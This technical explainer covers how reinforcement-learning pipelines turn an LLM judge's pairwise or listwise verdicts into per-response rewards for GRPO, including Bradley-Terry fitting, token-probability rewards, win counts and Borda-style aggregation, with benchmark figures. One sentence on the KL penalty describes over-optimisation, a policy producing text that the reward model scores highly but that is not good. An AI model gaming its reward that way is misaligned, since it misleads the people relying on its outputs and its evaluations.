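# Turning a judge model's rankings of responses into rewards for reinforcement learning

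## What does a judge model return, and why must it become a number?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model produces an output, receives a number that measures how good it was, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored higher. Developers of large language models use it late in training, once a model can already write fluently. In mathematics and programming, a program can produce the number by checking the final answer or running tests. There is no comparable check for a letter of condolence or career advice, because many responses are acceptable and there is no reference answer to compare them with. For such tasks, developers often use a second language model as a judge. It reads the candidate responses, writes an assessment and ends with a verdict such as "B is better".

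The training algorithm cannot use a judgment like "B is better" because it needs a number for every response. There are many ways to turn comparisons into numbers, and the choice can affect what the model learns.

The model being trained is called the policy. For each prompt, which is a question or an instruction, it writes several responses, which together form a group. The judge's final output is called its verdict, and the single number that a response ends up with is called its reward.

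### How a reward changes the policy

Training looks for the policy parameters $\theta$ that make the expected reward as large as possible:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; o\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,o)\,]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $o$ is a response that the policy $\pi_\theta$ generates for it, and $r$ is the reward. The raw reward is a poor guide to the size of each update, because whether a reward of 7 is high depends on whether the policy usually gets 3 or 9 on that prompt. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline from the reward, and the result is called the advantage.

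Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, gets its baseline from an additional neural network, typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops that network and uses the average reward of the group. For a group of $N$ responses with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_N$, the advantage of response $i$ is

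$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}$$

If four responses receive rewards of 7, 7, 8 and 10, the mean is 8 and the standard deviation is about 1.22, so the advantages are −0.82, −0.82, 0 and 1.63. Training makes the fourth response more likely and the first two less likely, with little effect on the third. If all four had received 8, every numerator would be zero and the policy would learn nothing about quality from the group.

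Implementations differ a little. *RankBuffer* (2026), a recent method for ranking rewards, computes the standard deviation with $N-1$ instead of $N$ and adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to the denominator to prevent division by zero. Group sizes vary more, with 8 responses per prompt in *RankBuffer* and 64 in *DeepSeekMath*.

Every token of a response (a token is a word or a piece of one) receives the same advantage $A_i$. The algorithm then maximises

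$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. A positive advantage pays the policy for raising that ratio and a negative one for lowering it. The clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio far beyond $1\pm\varepsilon$ in one go.

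The last term is the KL penalty. Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the penalty penalises the policy for diverging from a reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. It guards against over-optimisation, in which the policy learns to produce text that the reward model scores highly but that isn't good. *DeepSeekMath* set the penalty's coefficient, $\beta$, to 0.04. PPO implementations commonly subtract the penalty from the reward at each token, whereas GRPO keeps it in a separate term. Under GRPO, the advantages therefore depend only on the rewards, and the numbers derived from the judge's verdicts enter the formula for $A_i$ directly.

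### A scalar model and a judge

For years, rewards usually came from a discriminative reward model, a language model with a small layer that outputs one number in place of the next-word output. It reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a score $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ denotes the model's parameters.

People find it hard to give consistent scores and easier to say which of two responses they prefer, so the training data consist of comparisons. The bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952. Each response has a hidden score, and the chance that $y_a$ beats $y_b$ is the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference:

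$$P(y_a \succ y_b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_a)-r_\phi(x,y_b)\big) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(x,y_a)}}{e^{r_\phi(x,y_a)}+e^{r_\phi(x,y_b)}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the preference people actually expressed, averaged over a data set $D_r$ in which $y_a$ is always the preferred response:

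$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_a,y_b)\sim D_r}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_a)-r_\phi(x,y_b)\big)\Big]$$

The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred response one point above the other response, and 1.31 if one point below.

Under Bradley-Terry, odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. Because each response has a single hidden score, the model cannot represent a cycle in which A is favored over B, B over C, and C over A.

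Early reinforcement learning from human feedback also had to convert preferences into rewards. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a human overseer gave only preferences between pairs of short segments of behaviour. As *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) summarises it, the method was to assume that the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, fit a scalar reward model to them, and run ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward model's output.

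A generative reward model, or judge, keeps its ability to write text. In the basic recipe, described in *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the judge reads a task description, the prompt and two responses, and training raises the probability of the label, A or B, that matches the human preference. Newer judges write out their reasoning before they give the label. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a scalar model gives the same score every time it runs on the same input, while a judge can write a different assessment each time, so judgments from several runs can be combined by voting.

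*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) introduced a large set of human preference labels and trained both judge models and scalar reward models on it. The judges, which write before giving a verdict, scored slightly higher. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model picks the right response, the best judge reached 84.2% and the best scalar model 82.4%. On JudgeBench, a harder test of the same kind, the figures were 75.1% and 73.7%. Voting over 32 runs raised the judge's scores to 85.5% on RM-Bench and 78.6% on JudgeBench.

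These gains before voting are modest, and the two kinds of model had different starting points. The judges were built on a model already trained in reasoning, while the scalar models were built on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. A judge built on that same Llama model scored only 72.5% and 53.4%, the second barely above chance. Wang and colleagues ran a tighter comparison, training a judge and a scalar model from the same small model with the same preference labels. Their judge ranked responses clearly better, but it also learned from human-written explanations that the scalar model never saw.

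A scalar model does work equivalent to generating one token, while a judge may write hundreds. *HelpSteer3-Preference* puts the difference at more than a hundredfold per assessment and concludes that judges are much less practical for reinforcement learning. Training the judges on the full data set also took 3,264 hours on a node of eight H100 processors, compared with 30 hours for the scalar model. Seven months later, NVIDIA still used a judge of this design to train the model that *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes, with 16 responses per prompt.

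### The forms a verdict takes

A judge model can score one response alone (pointwise), compare two (pairwise) or compare several at once (listwise). In pairwise and listwise judging, the text at the end of the judge's assessment can take several forms.

- A label. The prompt in *Generative Reward Models* (2024) instructs the judge to compare two answers, explain briefly and then choose one. How much better the winner is may appear in the explanation, but the label does not carry it.
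- A tie. The prompt in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reserves the letter D for outputs of equal quality or cases the judge cannot decide. Judges may not use the option much. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 could answer A, B or TIE on 7,000 pairs, and it declared a tie on 3.9% of them.
- A graded preference. The judge in *Nemotron 3 Nano* returns a ranking score from 1, where the first response is far superior, to 6, where the second is. Six grades have no middle, so this scale cannot express a tie.
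- Two scores side by side. A prompt in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) asks for "Rating A" and "Rating B", each a whole number from 1 to 9, after a comparison of the two responses. Liu and colleagues extend the idea to any number of responses, with scores from 1 to 10 that a program extracts from the judge's critique.
- An ordering. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, shows the judge four responses in shuffled order and receives an answer such as B>D>A>C. A thinner variant, in a prompt from *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026), asks only for the best response and leaves the rest unranked.

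An ordering of four responses implies six pairwise verdicts. Naming only the best implies three, and says nothing about how the losers compare.

Some judges return more than one form of output, so even a single comparison needs a conversion rule. The judge in *Nemotron 3 Nano* gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 in addition to the ranking score $s_r$. The helpfulness scores are used unchanged unless they are equal, in which case the first response gains $3.5-s_r$ points and the second gains $s_r-3.5$. If both responses score 4 and the ranking score is 2, a clear preference for the first, their final scores are 5.5 and 2.5, three points apart. A pair with helpfulness scores of 5 and 4 stays one point apart, so the tie-breaking rule can separate tied responses by more than responses with different helpfulness scores. A tie with a clear preference may be rare in practice, because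 the guidelines for the human labels behind such judges reserve a clear preference for responses at least a point apart in helpfulness. Even so, the size of the gap is a by-product of the rule and wasn't derived from anything the judge wrote.

When a group has only two responses, the spacing of their rewards doesn't matter, because the GRPO formula turns any two different rewards into advantages of +1 and −1. With three or more responses, the advantages depend on the spacing and on how verdicts about pairs are converted into a reward $r_i$ for each response. Methods such as Direct Preference Optimization avoid this conversion by training the policy directly on preferred and rejected responses, without computing a reward. Wang and colleagues use its offline form, where the pairs come from a stored data set, as a baseline. GRPO instead learns from fresh samples of the current policy and needs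 a reward $r_i$ for each one.

### Four responses, six verdicts

A small example shows what the conversion has to cope with. The policy writes four responses, A, B, C and D, and the judge compares every pair once. A beats B and C. B beats C and D. C beats D. D beats A. Each row of the table gives one response's results against the others:

| | against A | against B | against C | against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
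| A | – | win | win | loss |
| B | loss | – | win | win |
| C | loss | loss | – | win |
| D | win | loss | loss | – |

Five of the six verdicts fit the ordering A, B, C, D. The sixth, D over A, does not. A beats B, B beats D, and D beats A, which forms a cycle, so no ordering can fit all three verdicts. A, C and D form a second cycle. Any ranking of these four responses therefore contradicts at least one verdict, and A, B, C, D is the only ranking that contradicts exactly one.

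Wang and colleagues report that such cycles can arise in the verdicts of generative reward models, and their method corrects for them. With four responses and no ties, the six pairwise verdicts can come out in $2^6 = 64$ ways. Only 24 of these, one for each possible ordering of the responses, are free of cycles, so a judge that guessed at random would produce a cycle in 40 cases out of 64. Real judges do far better than guessing, but larger groups need many more verdicts, which gives more chances for one to be inconsistent with the rest.

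A single cycle does not prove that the judge's preferences are incoherent. If the Bradley-Terry model held exactly, with hidden scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for A, B, C and D, D would still beat A in about 5% of comparisons, so the cycle in this table could be due to chance. It could also arise because the judge favours whichever response comes first in its prompt, or because it applies different criteria to different pairs. We can't determine which explanation is right from the table alone.

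Anyone who wants four rewards out of it has to settle four questions.

1. What should each response compete against? The table pits the four against one another. Wang and colleagues also test a variant in which each response meets a set of stored responses, known as anchors, and never meets its siblings.
2. How should the verdicts combine? Counting wins gives A and B two each, and C and D one each, so the cycle turns into ties. Tournament-GRPO, as *MatrixReward* (2026) describes it, sends the responses through single-elimination brackets instead and adds up the scores they collect.
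3. What value should each rank receive? An ordering does not say whether first place is slightly better than second or in a different class. *RMGAP* assigns 4, 3, 2 and 1. *RankBuffer* spaces its rewards evenly between 1 and −1.
4. What will the training algorithm do to those values? GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, and after that step the *RMGAP* and *RankBuffer* values give the same four advantages: 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

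## Why not use the judge's own score or its confidence as the reward?

Those four questions come up only if training uses nothing from the judge except wins and losses. Training could also use the probability the judge assigns to "A" or "B" before it prints its choice, which is already a number between 0 and 1. Or a developer could skip comparisons and ask the judge to grade each response out of ten. Both methods can work with one judge call per response. A group of eight then needs eight calls, compared with 28 if the judge compares every pair.

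### The probability of the verdict

A comparison needs a second response, and the usual choice is the policy's own default answer. For a prompt $x$, the policy writes a reference response $o_{\text{ref}}$ by greedy decoding, which means that it takes the most probable token at every step instead of sampling. The judge $\pi_\phi$ then reads its instructions $c$, the prompt, the sampled response $o$ as "Response A" and the reference as "Response B". The reward is the probability that the judge's label $w$ is A:

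$$r(x,o) = \pi_\phi(w=\text{A} \mid c, x, o, o_{\text{ref}})$$

A response on a par with the reference should get about 0.5, and a clear improvement something close to 1. Judges may favour whichever response comes first, so Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, run the comparison in both orders and average:

$$r(x,o) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\pi_\phi(\text{A} \mid c,x,o,o_{\text{ref}}) + \pi_\phi(\text{B} \mid c,x,o_{\text{ref}},o)\big]$$

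In theory, the judge's confidence carries as much information as a scalar model's score. When the judge chooses between only two labels, A and B, the probability of A is $\sigma(Z_A - Z_B)$, where $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ are the logits, the network's raw outputs before conversion to probabilities. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with logits in place of hidden scores.

ByteDance used this kind of reward to train a large reasoning model, according to its technical report, *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025). For tasks without checkable answers, such as creative writing, translation and role-play, the final reward was a pairwise judge's probability of answering "YES" or "NO". The method comes from *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), which combines a generative judge with a pairwise version of PPO.

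ByteDance reports that the judge made training more stable, particularly in runs that mixed these tasks with mathematics and code, but gives no figures for the improvement. It tentatively attributes the stability to the pairwise judge producing fewer outlier scores than a conventional reward model, which makes its rewards more compatible with those from the verifier that marks checkable answers. The report describes no reasoning step before the "YES" or "NO", so ByteDance may have avoided the main problem with using a judge's confidence as the reward.

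### What reasoning does to the probability

When a judge reasons before it answers, its overall preference for A is an average over every piece of reasoning $t$ that it might have written:

$$P(\text{A}\mid s) = \sum_t P(t \mid s)\,P(\text{A} \mid s, t)$$

where $s$ stands for everything in the judge's prompt. A single run contains only one $t$. If that text ends by concluding that the first response is clearer, the next token is almost certain to be A. The judge's uncertainty was about which reasoning it would write, and the label probability at the end of one run no longer shows it.

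Suppose the judge's reasoning leads it to choose A in 70% of runs. A reward of 0.7 would be a fair summary, but the judge's confidence in A is roughly 0.99 in those runs and roughly 0.01 in the rest. Using that confidence as the reward gives the right average, about 0.7, with a standard deviation of about 0.45. Averaging eight runs cuts the standard deviation to 0.16 but takes eight times as much compute.

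Wang and colleagues measured this effect in *RRC*, using a judge trained on HelpSteer3 that reasoned before answering. The probability of the label for a good response was at or below 0.1 in 42.3% of cases and at or above 0.9 in 46.0%, leaving 11.7% in between. Their judge was pointwise, however, and did not compare a response with a greedy reference. The mechanism should apply to both kinds of judge, but the percentages may differ.

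*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* provides independent evidence that reasoning narrows the spread of pairwise judges' output probabilities. With the options rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the spread was smaller with reasoning in every setting compared. When GPT-4o chose between two responses from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, the average standard deviation was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.318 and 0.215. But GPT-4o was nearly certain even without reasoning, since a standard deviation of 0.065 on a two-way choice corresponds to a probability of about 0.996 for one side. Switching off reasoning may therefore not restore useful gradations in a strong judge.

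When rewards saturate near 0 or 1, GRPO gives nearly the same advantage to all the responses in a group that are at the same extreme. If three of eight responses get rewards near 1 and five get rewards near 0, the three each receive an advantage of about 1.29 and the five about −0.77, even if one of the three is far better than the other two. The result can be worse when the whole group is near the same extreme. Rewards of 0.990, 0.992, 0.994 and 0.996 yield advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, exactly as rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would. Differences in the third decimal place, which may reflect only how the judge phrased its last sentence, then produce a full-sized update.

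*RRC* also objects that a judge's confidence does not measure how much two responses differ in quality, which would be true even if the probabilities were well spread. A judge can be 99% sure that an essay with one spelling mistake is worse than the same essay without it, although the gap is tiny. Under the Bradley-Terry model, confidence would increase with the gap, because a larger difference in hidden scores makes the verdict more predictable. But a judge's label probabilities are not guaranteed to follow that model.

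### Keeping the probability graded

The obvious fix is to remove the judge's reasoning, and *RRC* classifies *GRAM* as a method that does this. The judge in *GRAM* reads two responses and immediately predicts A or B. Its designers, several of whom also worked on *RRC*, were instead trying to build a reward model that generalises to unfamiliar data. They first trained it to write pairs of responses to 400,000 prompts without preference labels, and then trained it on preference labels.

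The second stage uses label smoothing, which moves a small share $\epsilon$ of the target probability from the correct label to the wrong one. When A is correct, the loss works out as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(Z_A - Z_B) + \epsilon\,(Z_A - Z_B)$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, which keeps falling as the gap between the logits grows. The second term increases with that gap. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the total loss is lowest at $\sigma(Z_A-Z_B)=1-\epsilon$. With *GRAM*'s setting of $\epsilon=0.1$, training moves the judge's probability towards 0.9 and penalises higher values. This directly limits saturation, although *GRAM* presents smoothing as an aid to generalisation.

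*GRAM*, built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ranked responses well, scoring 85.1% on RewardBench, compared with 80.0% for an ordinary generative judge and 74.1% for a scalar model trained on the same preferences. But judges without *GRAM*'s training can lose accuracy when they don't reason first. In the *Judgment Distribution* experiments, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at choosing between two RewardBench responses fell from 74.2% to 68.6% without reasoning, even when the calculation used its full probabilities. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 88.6% to 90.5%.

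### Win counts against token probability

In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of token probability as a reward. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,000 examples, then trained it with GRPO on 7,500 prompts, with eight responses per prompt. They used judges with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. In one set of runs, the reward was the judge's token probability when it compared a response with a greedy reference. A second set gave each response 0.1 for every other response to the same prompt that it beat, and a third gave it 0.1 for each of eight stored anchors that it beat.

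The table gives win rates in percent on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval2 and ArenaHardV2. In both, an evaluator model compares the policy's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. The evaluator for the final AlpacaEval2 assessment is GPT-5. The policy here reasons before it answers, and before reinforcement learning it scored 27.4 on AlpacaEval2 and 6.4 on ArenaHardV2.

| Reward | AlpacaEval2, 3B judge | ArenaHardV2, 3B judge | AlpacaEval2, 8B judge | ArenaHardV2, 8B judge |
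|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 30.5 | 7.0 | 33.2 | 7.4 |
| Token probability, judge reasons | 31.4 | 7.8 | 35.8 | 7.8 |
| Token probability, no reasoning | 32.4 | 7.2 | 35.1 | 8.0 |
| Wins against siblings | 36.4 | 8.8 | 38.7 | 9.0 |
| Wins against anchors | 35.8 | 9.8 | 39.4 | 11.0 |
| Wins against anchors, 8 votes per comparison | 37.5 | 10.2 | 41.3 | 11.2 |

Win counts score higher in every column. The paper's headline improvement on AlpacaEval2, from 35.8 to 41.3, includes the effect of the eight votes. Without them, the gain with the 8B judge is 2.9 points for siblings and 3.6 for anchors. Some of the ArenaHardV2 gaps are too small to rely on, because a win rate near 8% on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the table reports one figure per method with no spread over repeated runs. The result is more credible because it also holds with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct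 as the policy, where AlpacaEval2 rose from 30.9 with token probability to 33.2 with wins against siblings.

Removing the judge's reasoning didn't reliably help. It raised the AlpacaEval2 score by 1.0 point with the 3B judge, but lowered it by 0.7 with the 8B judge and by 2.5 in the Qwen run. These results test the general idea rather than *GRAM* itself, because the judges didn't go through *GRAM*'s first training stage.

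Counting wins among siblings takes more judge calls, so the extra computation might explain the gain. Wang and colleagues therefore gave the token-probability method the same number of calls as the ranking methods, using the 3B judge. On AlpacaEval2, it scored 32.8 with a majority vote over repeated runs and 30.1 with averaged probabilities, while counting wins scored 36.4 with siblings and 35.8 with anchors. On this evidence, extra calls account for at most 1.4 of the 5 points between token probability and wins against siblings. The gap was much narrower on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, where voting scored 45.2 and wins against siblings scored 45.6.

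Averaging over runs should undo saturation, because it recovers the judge's overall preference from individual near-certain verdicts. But averaging gave 30.1, which is worse than the 31.4 from a single run. Either differences of about a point are noise in this experiment, or saturation isn't the main problem.

The token-probability runs may also do worse because they compare every response with a single reference, while the win-count runs compare it with seven siblings or eight anchors. A single reference can't separate two responses that both beat it easily, however finely the judge expresses its confidence. The experiment changes the opponents and the form of the reward at the same time, and no run averages token probabilities over all seven siblings. *RRC* says the limitation lies in treating token probabilities as absolute rewards, not in the probabilities themselves. The results are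 therefore good evidence against using one probability from one comparison, but much weaker evidence against using probabilities at all.

### Grading responses one at a time

The other direct route is a pointwise score, which goes straight into the GRPO formula.

A judge's scores can fail to separate the responses in a group because the responses come from the same policy and tend to resemble one another, more so as training progresses. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents (models that use tools over many steps) on open-ended tasks such as travel planning. They describe scores within a group bunching into a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 0.9 on a scale that runs to 1, and call this discriminative collapse.

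A narrow band would be harmless if the scores were exact, because GRPO stretches any band to the same width. But the judge's score $\hat R_i$ is the response's true quality $R_i^*$ plus an error $\epsilon_i$, and GRPO stretches both. If the errors are independent of quality, the correlation between a response's advantage and its true quality is

$$\frac{\sigma_R}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_\epsilon^2}}$$

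where $\sigma_R$ is the spread of true quality within the group and $\sigma_\epsilon$ is the spread of the judge's errors. When the two are equal the correlation is 0.71. If the responses converge until $\sigma_R$ is a third of $\sigma_\epsilon$, it drops to 0.32. The advantages have a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, so the policy keeps taking steps of the same size in increasingly random directions.

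Zhang and colleagues took the responses to one query during training and had the judge score each repeatedly. Scores of the same response varied about as much as scores of different responses. The variation between responses comes from a single round of scoring, so it already includes the judge's noise, and real differences in quality may account for little of it. But this is a single query picked to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often groups of responses look like this.

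*ArenaRL* concludes that the judge should compare responses instead, but this helps only to the extent that part of the error is common to both responses and cancels when the judge compares them. This can happen, for example, when the judge happens to be strict in one run and lenient in the next. A judge comparing two nearly equal responses may also be guessing, and a ranking turns guesses into full-sized advantages just as readily.

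Printed grades also produce ties. *Judgment Distribution* found that on RewardBench, GPT-4o's most likely grade was the same for both responses in 17% of pairs on a nine-point scale and 20% on a 99-point scale. In these cases, the judge's probabilities for the possible grades often still favor one response. An expected score, $\sum_k k\,P(k)$, uses this information by weighting each grade $k$ by its probability, and it picked the right response in 72% of the nine-point ties. When GPT-4o graded without reasoning first, using the expected score instead of the most likely grade raised its accuracy over all pairs from 84.0% to 88.0%. When it reasoned first, the improvement shrank to 2.3 points, because here too reasoning concentrates the probability on one grade.

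### Training a pointwise judge on comparisons

Most of these measurements are of judges that weren't trained to grade consistently. A judge can learn to do so without human grades, by learning to score single responses from comparisons, as scalar reward models do. *J1* (2025) includes a pointwise judge trained only on pairwise labels, and *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea in detail.

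Their judge reads one response, writes a critique and gives a score from 0 to 10. The score varies from run to run, so they replace the fixed hidden scores of the Bradley-Terry model with random ones. The probability that the preferred response $y_c$ beats the rejected response $y_r$ becomes an average over the scores $s^c$ and $s^r$ that the judge might give them:

$$p(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(s^c - s^r)\big]$$

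In this case, the model being trained is the judge. It grades each response in a labelled pair four times, and GRPO reinforces the gradings that put the pair in the right order. In the version that worked best, a grading of the preferred response gets a reward of +1 if its score is above the rejected response's average, and a grading of the rejected response gets +1 if its score is below the preferred response's average. All other gradings get −1. For example, if the preferred response is scored 8, 7, 6 and 5 (average 6.5) and the rejected response 7, 6, 6 and 5 (average 6), the preferred response's 8 and 7 get +1, as do the rejected response's 6, 6 and 5. When human annotators had marked one response as much better, the score has to be above or below the other response's average by a full point.

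Song and colleagues also tried using the graded Bradley-Terry probability as the reward for each grading, and training collapsed. That reward keeps rising as the gap between scores widens, even after the order is right, so the scores drifted to the extremes.

On four reward-model benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter version averaged 77.2%, up from 73.8% for the model it started from. Averaging eight gradings per response raised this to 81.4%, close to the 81.8% of the best pairwise judge in the comparison. Part of that gain came from breaking ties, which fell from 8.2% of pairs to 0.47%. Comparing judges trained on identical data tells us more about the two formats. The pairwise judge scored 84.3% on RM-Bench and 71.1% on JudgeBench, while the pointwise one scored 79.6% and 74.6%. A scalar model scored 74.3% and 68.9%. Reasoning helped this judge too. Training the 8-billion-parameter version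 without the critique lowered its average on those two benchmarks from 74.0% to 71.6%.

Song and colleagues then used the judge to train a policy, Qwen2.5-7B, and tested it on subsets of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Accuracy rose from 47.9% to 54.0%, a larger gain than with RRM, a pairwise judge. When the judge graded each response four times, accuracy reached 56.6% and overtook that of RM-R1, another pairwise judge, at the same computing budget. Judging a group of eight responses took eight calls, compared with 32 for RRM. Judging took 210 seconds per training step, compared with 560 for RM-R1.

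So a pointwise judge trained on comparisons can compete with pairwise ones and takes less compute to run. It is less clear whether it avoids the compression that *ArenaRL* describes. The exam questions have right answers, so a group of responses will often include some that are plainly wrong, and such a group is easier to grade than eight similar travel plans. Song and colleagues also removed every training pair in which annotators saw little or no difference, because those pairs lowered accuracy. Their judge was therefore not directly trained to tell close responses apart, although a well-trained policy produces mostly close responses.

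## How do comparisons within a group become one reward per response?

A pairwise judge doesn't have to apply the same grading scale to every response, but its verdicts are about pairs. The simplest way to turn these verdicts into one reward per response is a round robin, in which the judge compares every pair in the group and each response earns reward for the comparisons it wins.

### Counting wins

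In a group of $N$ responses, the win count of response $o_i$ is

$$w_i = \sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}[o_i \succ o_j]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the judge prefers $o_i$ to $o_j$ and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the number of opponents, $N-1$, gives the win rate. A response that beats five of its seven siblings has a win count of 5 and a win rate of 0.71.

*RRC* multiplies the win count by 0.1, while the round-robin version of *ArenaRL* uses the win rate. Under GRPO, this choice matters only if the reward has other parts, because dividing by the standard deviation removes any constant factor applied to the whole reward. *RRC* also adds 1 point when a response follows the required format. Its results were stable for factors between 0.05 and 0.5 but gradually worsened above 1. The paper suggests that large factors make the normalisation unstable. A simpler explanation is that the wins outweigh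 the format reward, since with a factor of 1 and eight responses they contribute up to 7 points.

Without ties, every comparison produces exactly one win, so the average win rate in a group is always one half, however good or bad the responses are. Ties preserve this average only if each response gets half a win. Zhang and colleagues have the judge score each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, and add up each response's scores. The response with the higher total wins, and if the totals are equal, their formula gives neither a win. Suppose A beats B and C, B beats C, and D ties with all three. If a tie counts as half a win, D has 1.5 wins, which is the group average, so its advantage is 0. If a tie counts as no win, D has no wins and its advantage is −0.90, the same as C's.

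### Repeated and graded verdicts

A judge that reasons can reach different verdicts on the same pair, so developers may run each comparison several times. *RRC* takes a majority vote. If the judge picks the better response in 70% of runs, eight votes produce a majority for it 81% of the time and a 4–4 tie 14% of the time.

The alternative is to average the votes:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i} p_{ij}$$

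where $p_{ij}$ is the share of verdicts that favour $o_i$ over $o_j$. The judge's token probability can replace the share, but if the judge reasons first, the result is close to a plain win rate.

Majority voting makes each verdict more reliable but discards how close the pair was. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds and three responses have hidden scores of 2, 1.9 and 0. Their expected win counts are 1.41, 1.34 and 0.25. With enough votes, the averages, multiplied by $N-1$, approach these values. Win counts based on majority votes approach 2, 1 and 0 instead, which makes the gap between the first two responses as large as the gap between the second and third.

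When the judge is noisy, win counts reflect the size of quality differences on average because, as *RRC* argues, a much better response beats more of the group. But a perfectly consistent judge always produces win counts one apart, whatever the differences in quality.

If the judge returns a graded preference, the reward can use the size of each win. Let $m_{ij}$ be the margin by which $o_i$ beats $o_j$, with $m_{ji}=-m_{ij}$. On the six-point scale in *Nemotron 3 Nano*, for example, $3.5-s_r$ runs from 2.5, when the first response is far superior, to −2.5. Summing a response's margins has a statistical justification. If each margin is a noisy measurement of the difference between two hidden scores $s_i$ and $s_j$, least squares finds the scores that minimise

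$$\sum_{i<j}\big(m_{ij}-(s_i-s_j)\big)^2$$

When the round robin is complete and the scores are centred on zero, the solution is $s_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j\neq i} m_{ij}$. If every win has the same margin, this is the win count, shifted and rescaled.

Rewards based on score margins use more information than rewards based only on wins, but they let a single extreme score outweigh several narrow results. Zhang and colleagues collect scores for both responses but use only which total is higher, so in their round robin a win by 18 to 8 counts as much as one by 14 to 13. This protects training if the judge's scale drifts from one comparison to the next, but wastes information if the scores are meaningful.

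### The Borda count

In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed an election rule that amounts to counting wins. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. Counting wins in a round robin with one verdict per pair is a Borda count with the judge as the only voter, except that the judge's verdicts, unlike a voter's ranking, can contain cycles.

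With several votes per pair, averaging the votes still gives the Borda count, but taking the majority vote on each pair before averaging gives Copeland's method. The two methods can put different responses first. Suppose A beats B by 5 votes to 3, A beats C by 5 to 3, and B beats C by 8 to 0. A comes first under Copeland's method because it wins the majority against both B and C. B comes first under Borda, with 11 votes to A's 10 and C's 3.

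Under Borda's rule, the relative standing of two candidates can depend on who else is running, a well-known weakness that also affects rewards. In the earlier four-response example, where every verdict except D's win over A fits the order A, B, C, D, A and B have two wins each. If the policy had never sampled D, A would have two wins and B only one. Drawing more responses per prompt makes rewards depend less on which responses happen to be sampled, because each response is compared with a more representative sample of what the policy writes.

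### Fitting hidden scores

Another method is to assume the Bradley-Terry model and find the hidden scores that make the judge's verdicts most probable. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of times $o_i$ beat $o_j$, the fit maximises

$$\sum_{i\neq j} n_{ij}\log\sigma(s_i-s_j)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $s_i$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{j\neq i} n_{ij} = \sum_{j\neq i}(n_{ij}+n_{ji})\,\sigma(s_i-s_j)$$

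The left side is the number of wins $o_i$ had, and the right side is the number the model predicts. The fit adjusts the scores until the two numbers match for every response.

In a complete round robin, the resulting order is the same as the order by win count. To see why, suppose the judge compares each pair once, and add $\sigma(s_i-s_i)=\tfrac12$ to both sides:

$$w_i+\tfrac12=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sigma(s_i-s_j)$$

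The sum on the right now includes every response, so it is the same increasing function of $s_i$ for all of them. The scores therefore rank the responses in the same order as their win counts, with the same ties, and the fit can change only the spacing between scores.

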